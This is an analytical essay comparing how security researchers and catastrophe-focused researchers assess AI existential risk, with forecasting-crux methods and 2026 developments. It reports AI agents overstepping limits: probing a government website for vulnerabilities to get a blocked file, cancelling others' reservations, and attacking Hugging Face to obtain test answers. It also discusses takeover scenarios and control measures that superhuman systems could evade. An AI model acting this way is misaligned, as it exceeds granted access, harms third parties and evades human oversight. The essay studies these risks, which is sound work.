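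Schneier's account of how AI goes wrong has moved closer to that of catastrophe-focused researchers. In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), he and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan compare AI agents to genies that grant wishes exactly as worded. One agent got someone into a full gym class by canceling other people's reservations. Alignment researchers have said for years that nobody can list every restriction on a goal in advance, and Raghavan and Schneier argue the same. But they expect laws, courts and public opinion to shape AI eventually, as they did earlier technologies, usually after a lot of preventable damage.

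Yudkowsky and Soares fear a superintelligence with goals that nobody gave it. They consider this worse than a genie that takes instructions too literally, because a better grasp of context would help the genie, while the superintelligence might understand what its makers meant and not care. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but they ended up craving ice cream. Training could similarly reward helpful behavior and still produce a system with strange desires that appear only in new situations.

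Schneier's ranking of the dangers is not entirely consistent. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), adapted from an August talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, he compares people who use AI to find loopholes in tax codes and financial rules with AI systems that exploit loopholes unprompted. He considers the unprompted kind worse, because people might never find out. But in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026), from September, he is "much more worried about human hackers enhanced with this technology" than about AI acting on its own. The two views, neither of which involves extinction, are compatible if the first is about hidden damage to institutions and the second is about cyberattacks.

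The September essay also discusses OpenAI agents looking for drug-spending figures on an Australian government website. When the site blocked a download, the agents probed it for vulnerabilities and eventually fetched the file from a test server. Schneier stresses that the file was public. He dislikes headlines about AI "going rogue" because they shift responsibility away from the people who wrote the prompts, often the AI companies themselves. A catastrophe-focused researcher would worry less about the file than about the agents' readiness to try attacks that nobody requested. Schneier accepts that AI systems sometimes do this, so the disagreement is about what it implies for stronger systems.

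By 2026, Schneier's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares was mostly about the threat model. He expects many failures and many human attackers to do great harm to society, while they expect a single adversary that society can't survive.

### Dullien's objections to a sudden takeover

Dullien, a security researcher who trained as a mathematician, attacks the takeover story itself. His *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)* (2024) responds to a 2023 podcast interview with Yudkowsky. In the interview's scenario, people build an AI that makes better decisions than any human and set it to work on improving itself. The AI gains an immense technological lead, comes into conflict with humanity, and persuades some people to do the physical work it needs to build something lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares defended a similar story in their 2025 book, which addresses most of the same objections,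 though not in reply to Dullien.

Dullien argues that an AI trained on text will have a poor picture of reality. Probability textbooks are full of biased coins, for example, but when he and another mathematician tried to make one with pliers and tape, they found it very hard to get even a 52:48 bias. Much practical knowledge is also never written down, which is why cooks and woodworkers learn from other cooks and woodworkers.

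The coin is not a great example, because Dullien wrote down what he learned and a model can now read it. AI developers are also collecting other kinds of data. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a glove from Meta that records touch and hand position while people handle objects. But the general point has held up fairly well. In the laboratory trial, for example, 2025 language models didn't noticeably help novices with hands-on work.

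A related objection is that reasoning can't replace experiments. Dullien assumes that Chinese state hackers have stolen every document the big chipmakers ever put on a computer, but points out that this hasn't enabled China to make cutting-edge chips. The documents leave out the details of how to run the process. A wafer of chips also takes at least five to eight weeks to make, however clever the designer is. He thinks AI's success at the board game Go misled people, because the rules of Go never change and a computer can simulate future games with little computation.

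Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a superintelligence would need experiments, but think few would be enough. In the passages that Kraus quotes, they expect it to use advanced simulations, "squeeze every drop of information" from existing data, and design its inventions with enough margin to work despite some uncertainty. They also expect it to use its first experiments to develop faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that it would make microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

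The AI results of 2026 don't settle this. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was an extraordinary achievement, but mathematics is like Go in the ways that matter to Dullien, since its rules are fixed and a computer can check a formal proof with little computation. Software is similar, because an attacker can often test an exploit in seconds. The results therefore weaken his case against expecting AI to do harm through computers, but leave it mostly intact for harm that requires new physical technology.

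An AI might not need new technology, though. A reader commenting on an essay by the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested that if people put AI in charge of ordinary robots and infrastructure, it could one day cut off what people need to live. This is also a reply to one of Dullien's thought experiments, in which he asks how quickly an orca could kill everyone if it had all of humanity's written knowledge and a keyboard for sending emails. He argues that humans needed thumbs and fire as well as intelligence. But an AI would start in a world where humans had already built the tools and connected many of them to computers.

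Dullien also finds it baffling that the AI in these stories always has a series of nearly risk-free moves, and that people notice nothing until the end. Military planners use random numbers in war games because plans often go wrong. He expects a real conflict to last a long time, with many chances for people to respond.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare people fighting an AI to a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army. If the sides were that unequal, the AI could make mistakes and still win. Kraus replies that people might have billions of AI agents on their side, and could use cheap models to watch for signs of plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone would know how to keep those agents loyal.

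Kraus also criticized the book's story because its intelligence agencies keep blaming human hackers for attacks by Sable, the fictional AI. That detail now seems more realistic. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) write in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* that the attack on Hugging Face "looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group". But the AI's role came out within the month, which fits Dullien's expectation that an AI can't act for long without leaving evidence.

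How much protection this gives depends on what people do after a failed attempt. Suppose each takeover attempt has a 5% chance of success. If the first failure leads governments to ban such systems permanently, the total risk is 5%. If developers fix the particular flaw and continue, and there are 20 independent attempts, the total risk is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. OpenAI released stronger models within months of the Hugging Face attack, but that attack did limited damage and is a poor guide to how governments would treat an attempt to seize power.

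Dullien's remaining argument draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists usually work within an accepted framework, or paradigm, until a revolution replaces it. Scientists write differently after a revolution, so Dullien expects a model that learns by predicting the next word of existing text to stay stuck in the old paradigm. He noted that the models of 2024 couldn't write a passage made up of word pairs that were rare or absent in their training data.

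The results of 2026 weaken this argument more than the others. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct solutions, so the models do more than imitate text. In the book's story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis from the beginning, and AI has now helped solve it in reality. Clark also reports that mostly automated researchers have proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Neither proof is a revolution in Kuhn's sense, because people had already posed both questions within existing theory. But an AI could do great harm without such a revolution, since hackers and virus designers mostly apply existing science.

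Dullien attributes the disagreement partly to background. He writes that few people who worry about existential risk seem to have any experience in manufacturing, materials science or even basic woodworking. But Yudkowsky and Soares also draw on engineering, comparing alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure software, where a design can pass its tests and still fail in use. Both sides believe that complicated projects rarely work the first time. Dullien concludes that an AI's plan to take over would fail, while Yudkowsky and Soares conclude the same about people's plan to make the AI safe.

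The dispute seems to be more about the threat model, especially how capable the adversary would be, and about standards of evidence than about when superintelligence will arrive. Dullien wants demonstrations, while Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to rely on argument because they think a full demonstration would kill everyone. The main question of timing is how fast a takeover would happen once it began. Dullien could accept that superintelligence will arrive soon and still expect people to have time to fight back.

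### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI needs contact with the real world to progress, but their exchange with the other side has been much friendlier. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent.

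Members of both groups then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the magazine Asterisk published in November 2025. Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. At a two-day workshop that July, he, Kapoor and Larsen had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

The statement uses "strong AGI" for AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they can do, faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that AI will remain a fairly normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that its arrival within the next decade would not be normal at all. Neither group would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Both say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system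 as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not control anything critical.

They disagree about what comes later:

| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon |
| How would it come about? | AI automates AI research and progress accelerates | Slow feedback from use in the real world |
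| How long will AI make simple mistakes that a competent person wouldn't? | Probably less than ten years | Much longer |
| Can people control AI by means other than alignment? | Yes for weaker systems, but such controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman | Other controls will help manage its effects |

The main dispute here is timing, and the first two rows are closely connected. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow progress because they don't think a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The skeptics in the 2023 study, by contrast, expected powerful AI by 2100 but doubted that it would lead to catastrophe. Evidence that strong AGI was close would therefore undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's position more than the skeptics'. Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns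 to improve itself.

The last row concerns the threat model, which the two groups could still disagree about even if they agreed on when strong AGI would arrive. If it arrived in 2033, Narayanan and Kapoor might still trust measures such as limits on what a system can access, while *AI 2027* implies that a superhuman system would get around them.

Events since the statement have mostly not shown which group is right. For example, both thought AI might match the best people on all the major benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, including the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, so a high score on that test does little to favor either group. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, though the model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

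Both groups also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical results of 2026 make this look too cautious, at least for mathematics. The error is probably a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slower progress in general. The *AI 2027* forecasters have also made mistakes in the other direction. Between April and November 2025, they moved their median dates for strong AGI back by two to four years.

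In July 2026, the *AI 2027* team proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor reported that the plan relies on the United States and China agreeing to a temporary pause in frontier research. Three weeks later, Schneier dismissed such pauses as futile. They disagree about what governments can achieve, and would still disagree if everyone gave the same probability of catastrophe.

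### Nielsen on power in anyone's hands

Nielsen thinks the debate about rogue AI has distracted people from a more basic danger, which is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, whether a person or the AI itself. People who find rogue AI implausible may wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. Those who find it plausible may put all their effort into alignment, which makes AI more useful and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities.

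Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligent system to design a highly contagious and lethal virus. He considers the obvious objections. Developers can train a system to refuse, but the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that removing such limits from one open model cost only a few hundred dollars. Few people want to end the world, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s. It recruited more than 10,000 members and, according to one historian, had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks had limited success but killed dozens. Nielsen notes that Aum was more competent than many groups with similar aims, and worries that AI would make such competence much more common.

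The argument depends on what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such technologies exist. Nobody knows of one today. If one existed, the risk would depend heavily on how many people could use it. Suppose that one person in 100 million, or about 80 people worldwide, would want to use it, and that each of them who had access would have a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year. The yearly risk would be 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or 55%, if all 80 had access, and 1% if only one did.

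Nielsen thinks the best objection is that institutions will respond to smaller problems along the way, as they did when countries agreed to protect the ozone layer. He expects this to work for a while, so people who worry about catastrophe will mostly seem wrong in the short term. But sudden advances can surprise even experts. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and advised President Truman, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

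Some readers of the essay defended alignment research. One suggested that people could align a superintelligence with the principle of not developing technologies that institutions can't keep up with. Nielsen answers in the essay that somebody else would build a system without that principle. Another reader argued that the defenses Nielsen favors would help only temporarily, and that only an aligned superintelligence could provide lasting safety.

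For security researchers, the main lesson of Nielsen's argument is that doubting AI will go rogue doesn't by itself justify a low estimate of catastrophe. Schneier, for example, already agrees with most of the argument. He calls modern AI a universal adviser for people who want to do harm, and he notes that nobody can enforce safeguards on open models. To accept the rest, he would have to believe that a recipe for ruin exists and that defenders couldn't stop it, and he claims neither in his 2026 essays on cyberattacks.

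Part of the apparent gap between the two sides comes from terminology. Nielsen uses "existential risk" as shorthand for both extinction and catastrophes that might "only" kill hundreds of millions of people. Schneier compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war in 2023, so he accepted that it poses an existential risk by that definition.

Nielsen's explanation of the skeptics' views is probably incomplete. The 2022 tournament's gap on nuclear war suggests that many of them may doubt anything could kill nearly everyone, whoever caused it.

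Nielsen thinks the disagreement is ultimately about standards of evidence. Some people want concrete proof before they worry, while others will act on simple models and plausible scenarios. He compares this to the early debate about climate change, when the scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Researchers began to develop satisfactory models in the 1950s and 1960s and reached a consensus in the 1980s and 1990s. Nielsen doubts that research on superintelligence can progress the same way, because nobody can predict in detail what a system much smarter than its makers would do.

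## What evidence would move each group?

In the 2023 study of concerned experts and skeptics, the concerned experts expected news about alignment research to change their estimates most. The skeptics expected to respond to deadlier technologies and to AI systems that did harm in pursuit of power. Learning the answer to even the best question the two groups shared would, on average, close only about a twentieth of the gap between a typical concerned expert and a typical skeptic. Nobody seems to have asked a sample of security researchers the same questions, so the most detailed evidence about them comes from one person, Nicholas Carlini, who has explained how he came to worry.

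### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. Rosenberg et al. and their participants came up with about 250 cruxes and turned the 37 most promising into forecasting questions, all but one of which resolve by about 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For each question, they estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was yes. The organizers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no.

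They could do this because a coherent forecaster's present estimate is the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is. If *p* is the present estimate, *c* the chance of a yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the estimates after a yes and after a no, then

*p* = *c* × *p*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *p*₀

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example for each side:

| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic |
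|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of a yes | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate after a yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate after a no | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Weighted average | 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0% | 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0% |

A yes answer cuts this concerned forecaster's risk estimate by three-quarters but more than triples the skeptic's.

The value of information (VOI) measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. Averaging the changes in percentage points would be simpler, but a skeptic who went from 0.1% to 0.2% would then hardly count. Rosenberg and colleagues think such a change often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, so they used logarithms:

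VOI = *c* × D(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*p*₀, *p*)

D(*x*, *y*) = *x* × log(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *x*) × log((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, D is how much someone who now believes *x* expects to improve their score by stating *x* instead of the old estimate *y*.

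With logarithms to base 10, the concerned forecaster's crux has a value of information (VOI) of 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or 0.0127. The skeptic's has a VOI of 0.0023. The maximum possible VOI, from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, is 0.244 for a forecaster who puts the risk at 25% and 0.024 for one who puts it at 1%. The two cruxes therefore provide about 5% and 9.5% of their respective maximums. About half of the participants in each group had a personal best crux at least that good.

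Skeptics can't expect large changes in their estimates very often, which partly explains why they seem stubborn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole estimate.

The value of discrimination (VOD) measures whether an answer would bring two people closer together. If their estimates are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is J(*a*, *b*) = D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*), and

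VOD = J(*a*, *b*) − [*k* × J(*a*₁, *b*₁) + (1 − *k*) × J(*a*₀, *b*₀)]

The two people usually disagree about the chance of a yes as well, so *k* is a compromise, the geometric mean of their odds converted back into a probability. A positive VOD means they can expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative one means they can expect to disagree more.

In one invented example, Alice puts the chance of AI doom at 60% and Bob puts it at 1%, so their disagreement is 1.28. Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and Bob is 99% sure it won't, which makes *k* 50%. If it arrives, Bob will agree with Alice and their disagreement will fall to zero. If it doesn't, Alice will stay at 60% but Bob will drop to 0.4%, and their disagreement will grow to 1.53. The VOD is 1.28 − 0.5 × 1.53, or about 0.52, which makes AGI's arrival an excellent crux for them.

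### The cruxes of 2023

The real cruxes were much weaker. The table gives medians for some of the strongest and weakest cruxes. Because these are medians, the rows don't average exactly to either group's overall estimate.

| Question (by 2030) | Concerned: chance of yes | Estimate if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of yes | Estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
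| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
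| AI sways a democratic election without anyone telling it to | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 18% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Evaluators find specified dangerous autonomous capabilities | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| AI solves one of a few famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
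| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

For both groups, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned experts would have followed a change of view among alignment researchers, and the skeptics would have followed one among superforecasters. Each group would have been much less influenced by the other's peers. One skeptic explained that alignment researchers seemed to think very differently and hadn't been convincing so far, so a change in their views might not be a reason to follow them. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants treated a change of mind among their peers as a sign of surprising new evidence, which is sensible but doesn't identify what that evidence would be.

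Another leading crux for the concerned experts was whether anyone could make powerful AI safe. Lethal technologies mattered to the skeptics because many of them doubted that anything could kill everyone in a short time. Many also doubted that AI systems would seek power by default. A theoretical solution to alignment would not change the median skeptic's risk estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues see this as part of a general pattern in which the concerned experts gave much more weight to theoretical arguments and trusted alignment specialists more.

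Near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. Growth of 4% a year would not be very surprising by historical standards, and many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe. The one question with a later deadline asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. It was the most informative question of all for the concerned experts. Across both groups, however, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, while eight thought the opposite. Some saw it as evidence that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI was close.

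The strongest shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems had certain dangerous autonomous capabilities. It was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned expert. In the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues treat as typical, the skeptic's risk estimate was 0.2% and the concerned expert's was 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If a group reached that conclusion, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned expert would become much more worried and the skeptic hardly at all. Otherwise, it would narrow to 19 points. They report an expected gap of 21.48 points, based on a 22% chance that a group reaches that conclusion.

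That figure comes from applying the 5.35% reduction in disagreement, measured on the logarithmic scale, to the gap in percentage points. Averaging the two gaps directly gives about 21.7 points. Either way, the typical pair would still disagree by more than 21 points, and most of the convergence would come from concerned experts lowering their estimates if the answer is no.

The question about cyberattacks, the subject closest to security research, hardly affected risk estimates. The question was whether, before 2030, AI would play a part in at least half of the ten costliest attacks and a breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. The median concerned expert's risk estimate stayed at 21% whatever the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data package gives the example of a skeptic who gave a 15% chance of a yes and would have kept a risk estimate of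 3% either way. A security researcher could therefore persuade people about AI-enabled attacks without changing anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

Each group had eleven people, so much of the ranking could be due to chance. When Rosenberg and colleagues randomly redrew their samples many times, the concerned experts' top few questions kept their places. The skeptics' top question ranked above any given other question in only about three-quarters of the samples, and the order of their weaker questions was mostly noise.

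### Carlini's change of view

Carlini has spent most of his career attacking machine learning systems. In 2019, OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner to discuss the implications of its new language model, GPT-2. He recalls in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) that he went on Google's behalf to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons, because the model was too incompetent to hurt anyone and the people who worried about its successors had a point.

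Rapid progress seems to be the most basic of several things that changed Carlini's mind. He says that readers who don't expect models to become much more capable will find the rest of his case unconvincing. Cost matters nearly as much. A personalized scam once took a person hours or days of research, so criminals saved the effort for rich targets. A model can research every victim, without the qualms a person might have about cheating a pensioner. Carlini says models had become a hundred times cheaper in three years. Mass surveillance could spread for the same reason, because governments would need fewer people to watch everyone else and would face less risk that one of them would refuse or leak.

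He also worries because researchers in his own field have made too little progress, after a decade of work, on defending models against deliberate attacks, and companies are now connecting those models to important systems. He imagines a bank that lets a model approve business loans, and a gang that finds a string of characters that makes it approve any application. The same weakness could let someone bypass a model's refusal to help with a biological weapon.

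When Carlini wrote *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), a written version of a conference talk, he was spending about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction. This work included measuring how well models can automate hacking. When researchers introduced one benchmark that year, the best model found about 13% of its vulnerabilities. A few months later, a newer model found 66% in thirty attempts. Carlini argues that thirty attempts is a fair test because attackers can easily tell whether an attack has worked and keep trying until it does.

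He still doubts the most extreme predictions. He mostly disagrees with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and calls the extinction scenario in *AI 2027* coherent but quite unlikely. His main argument is that an AI able to kill everyone would need more intelligence and independence than one that runs scams or takes jobs, so extinction is less likely than those harms and would come after them. This argument is sound, but it only puts an upper limit on the probability of extinction. If the earlier harms are nearly certain, that probability could be anywhere from negligible to very high.

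Carlini admits that his advice to start with near-term harms assumes slow progress. If an AI rewrote its own code and became superhuman within days or weeks, people would have no time to learn from smaller disasters. He considers this unlikely, but he doesn't dismiss the possibility that, even with slow progress, people might see the disasters coming and fail to act.

Carlini gives no probability of extinction in either essay, so nobody can say how far his estimate moved. He did change his judgment of how much harm AI could do, mostly because of evidence about capability and cost. The 2023 participants had found many questions of this kind to be weak cruxes. These results are consistent because the participants were asked only about existential catastrophe, while Carlini's concern grew most about harms well short of it.

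Carlini may also be an unusual security researcher. He wrote the first essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, and he says in the second that he stands to gain if language models succeed. When he spoke at CRYPTO, a leading cryptography conference, one cryptographer asked why he was trying to recruit people who hadn't created the problem and just wanted to work on their proofs. Carlini had no great counterargument. The objection was about whose job it is to deal with the problem, so the cryptographer might have agreed with him about the danger.

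### The events of 2026

One of the 2023 questions, which asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem, has almost certainly resolved. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, and the AI-assisted proof came in November 2026. The concerned experts had given a yes by 2030 a 10% chance, and the skeptics 20%. Yet the median skeptic had planned to raise their risk estimate only from 0.10% to 0.12% after a yes, and the median concerned expert would have been slightly less worried after a yes than after a no. So the proof, though very surprising, should hardly change either group's estimate, unless they now think they misjudged its importance.

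METR's work on time horizons provides broader evidence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

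Progress on checkable tasks should worry security-focused researchers in particular, for the reason Carlini gave about repeated attempts. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so hacking is closer to METR's coding tasks than most office work is. For catastrophe-focused researchers, this progress is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. The concerned experts of 2023 would have put the risk at 25% if AI could reliably write long programs without bugs and 16% if it couldn't, but they already expected that it would. The median skeptic's estimate would have stayed at 0.12%.

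Models did much worse when METR tested their judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. METR's result should lower the estimates of anyone whose worries depend on AI taking over all AI research within a year or two, because choosing what to study is a large part of research.

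People also disagree about how much such charts can show. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has a scale on which each step up means the same amount of improvement. If so, steady exponential growth in task length could reflect fast or slow growth in what people care about. That is a fair reason not to predict dates from the curve. But even without such a scale, a model that can do a day's work on its own is more useful to a hacker than one that can do an hour's.

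Evidence from inside a leading company suggests that AI progress is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes the main finding as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably behind most of the increase. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.) A yes to the closest question from 2023 required an AI to write and release a better AI programmer without anyone asking. That would have raised the concerned experts' risk estimate from about 21% to 30% and the skeptics' from 0.1% to 0.2%. The doubling at Anthropic falls short of that requirement but makes a yes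 more likely.

Two findings about security are more directly relevant to the other group. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits, so a 128-bit strength, for example, would fall to 64 bits and the attacker's work would be divided by 2⁶⁴. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the flaw, while the model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run.

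Security-focused researchers should raise their estimates of what AI can do for a well-funded attacker. In March 2025, Carlini had set aside the possibility of models that could break widely used encryption, because everyone would agree it was bad. The HAWK case was less serious, because nobody had deployed HAWK and its designers withdrew it the next day. The case is also evidence that AI can help defenders, since they found the weakness first. Catastrophe-focused researchers can take it as evidence that AI can make discoveries experts have missed. It gives skeptics little reason to change their estimates, since it involved neither a weapon nor an AI acting against people's wishes.

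In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers used either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

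This is almost exactly what Carlini had predicted. It should raise estimates of annual losses but barely affect estimates of extinction. In a model that multiplies attackers, attempts, success rates and damage, tripling the attempts triples the loss even if every attack is old. Someone who expected criminals to be using AI for entirely new kinds of attack by now should become only a little less worried. The HAWK result shows that the best models could already find something new, and criminals with cheaper models may just be some months behind. Criminals also have little reason to invent new attacks while the old ones still work.

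The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was the most relevant test for the skeptics. One of the 2023 questions counted an AI hacking on its own initiative as a form of power-seeking, but the answer would be yes only if the developers also tried to disable or destroy the system because of it. Even a clear yes would have raised the median skeptic's risk estimate to only 0.20%.

Rosenberg and colleagues note that a person who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely will imagine that most yes answers are technicalities, while a worried person will imagine something frightening. This incident illustrates the problem. The models broke out, apparently only to get the answers to a test, so a skeptic can emphasize the limited goal and a concerned expert can emphasize the breakout. METR's investigation of the agents' behavior could help, but the two sides would still have to agree on what that behavior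 implies for stronger systems.

Few people have published changes to their risk estimates. Mowshowitz writes that METR's assessment of Anthropic "updated many towards shorter timelines", but this describes a change in expected dates, not in risk estimates. As of early December 2026, neither the participants in the 2023 study nor any sample of security researchers seems to have published new probabilities in response to these events. The directions given here are therefore inferred from people's stated cruxes and models, and nobody has shown that their estimates moved that way.

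### Findings that would lower concern

The concerned experts named several findings that would reassure them. A solution to alignment that most careful thinkers accepted would lower their median risk estimate to 2%. The median would fall to 8% if someone built a capable language model that never described violence, whatever the input, and showed this through theory as well as tests. The choice of violence was incidental, and several participants said that such a proof would require a much deeper understanding of how models work.

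The concerned group would also become less worried if AI slowed down. An enforced international pause of at least six months would bring their median to 9%, and a fall in corporate investment to a quarter of its 2021 level would bring it to 10%. The skeptics' median would move to 0.09% and 0.05%, respectively. Participants reported what they would believe after learning of each event, so these figures don't measure how much a pause itself would reduce the risk, because a world that could agree on one would probably be handling AI well in other ways too.

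Carlini's test is simpler. If he knew language models would level off within about a year, he would advise researchers not to work on the more speculative risks, because the models of 2025 posed no existential threat. If he knew they could do anything a person can do within two years, he would tell more people to work on long-term risks. He couldn't say which would happen. He recommends that people write down in advance what they would do if a model reached a given ability, so that they can't quietly move the threshold later.

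Growth in time horizons has shown little sign of leveling off so far. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicted early in 2026 that this growth would probably slow in that year or the next, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. The prediction has another year to come true. If it does, people who expect powerful AI within a few years should expect it later.

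It would be reassuring if models kept failing at judgment, even if they could complete longer and longer tasks. If models could complete month-long programming tasks in 2028 but METR's staff still found AI-designed evaluations useless, that would suggest that skill at checkable work doesn't carry over to running a research program. Catastrophe-focused researchers who expect AI to improve itself rapidly would then lose one of their main reasons for expecting it.

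Security-focused researchers would be most reassured if losses stayed flat while attacks multiplied. That would mean defenders were keeping up, perhaps by using the same models to find and fix flaws first. Insurers and police could see this in their figures within a year or two, whereas the question about dangerous autonomous capabilities stays open until the end of 2030. But the concerned experts' answers on cyberattacks suggest that even very good news of this kind would barely change their estimates of extinction risk.
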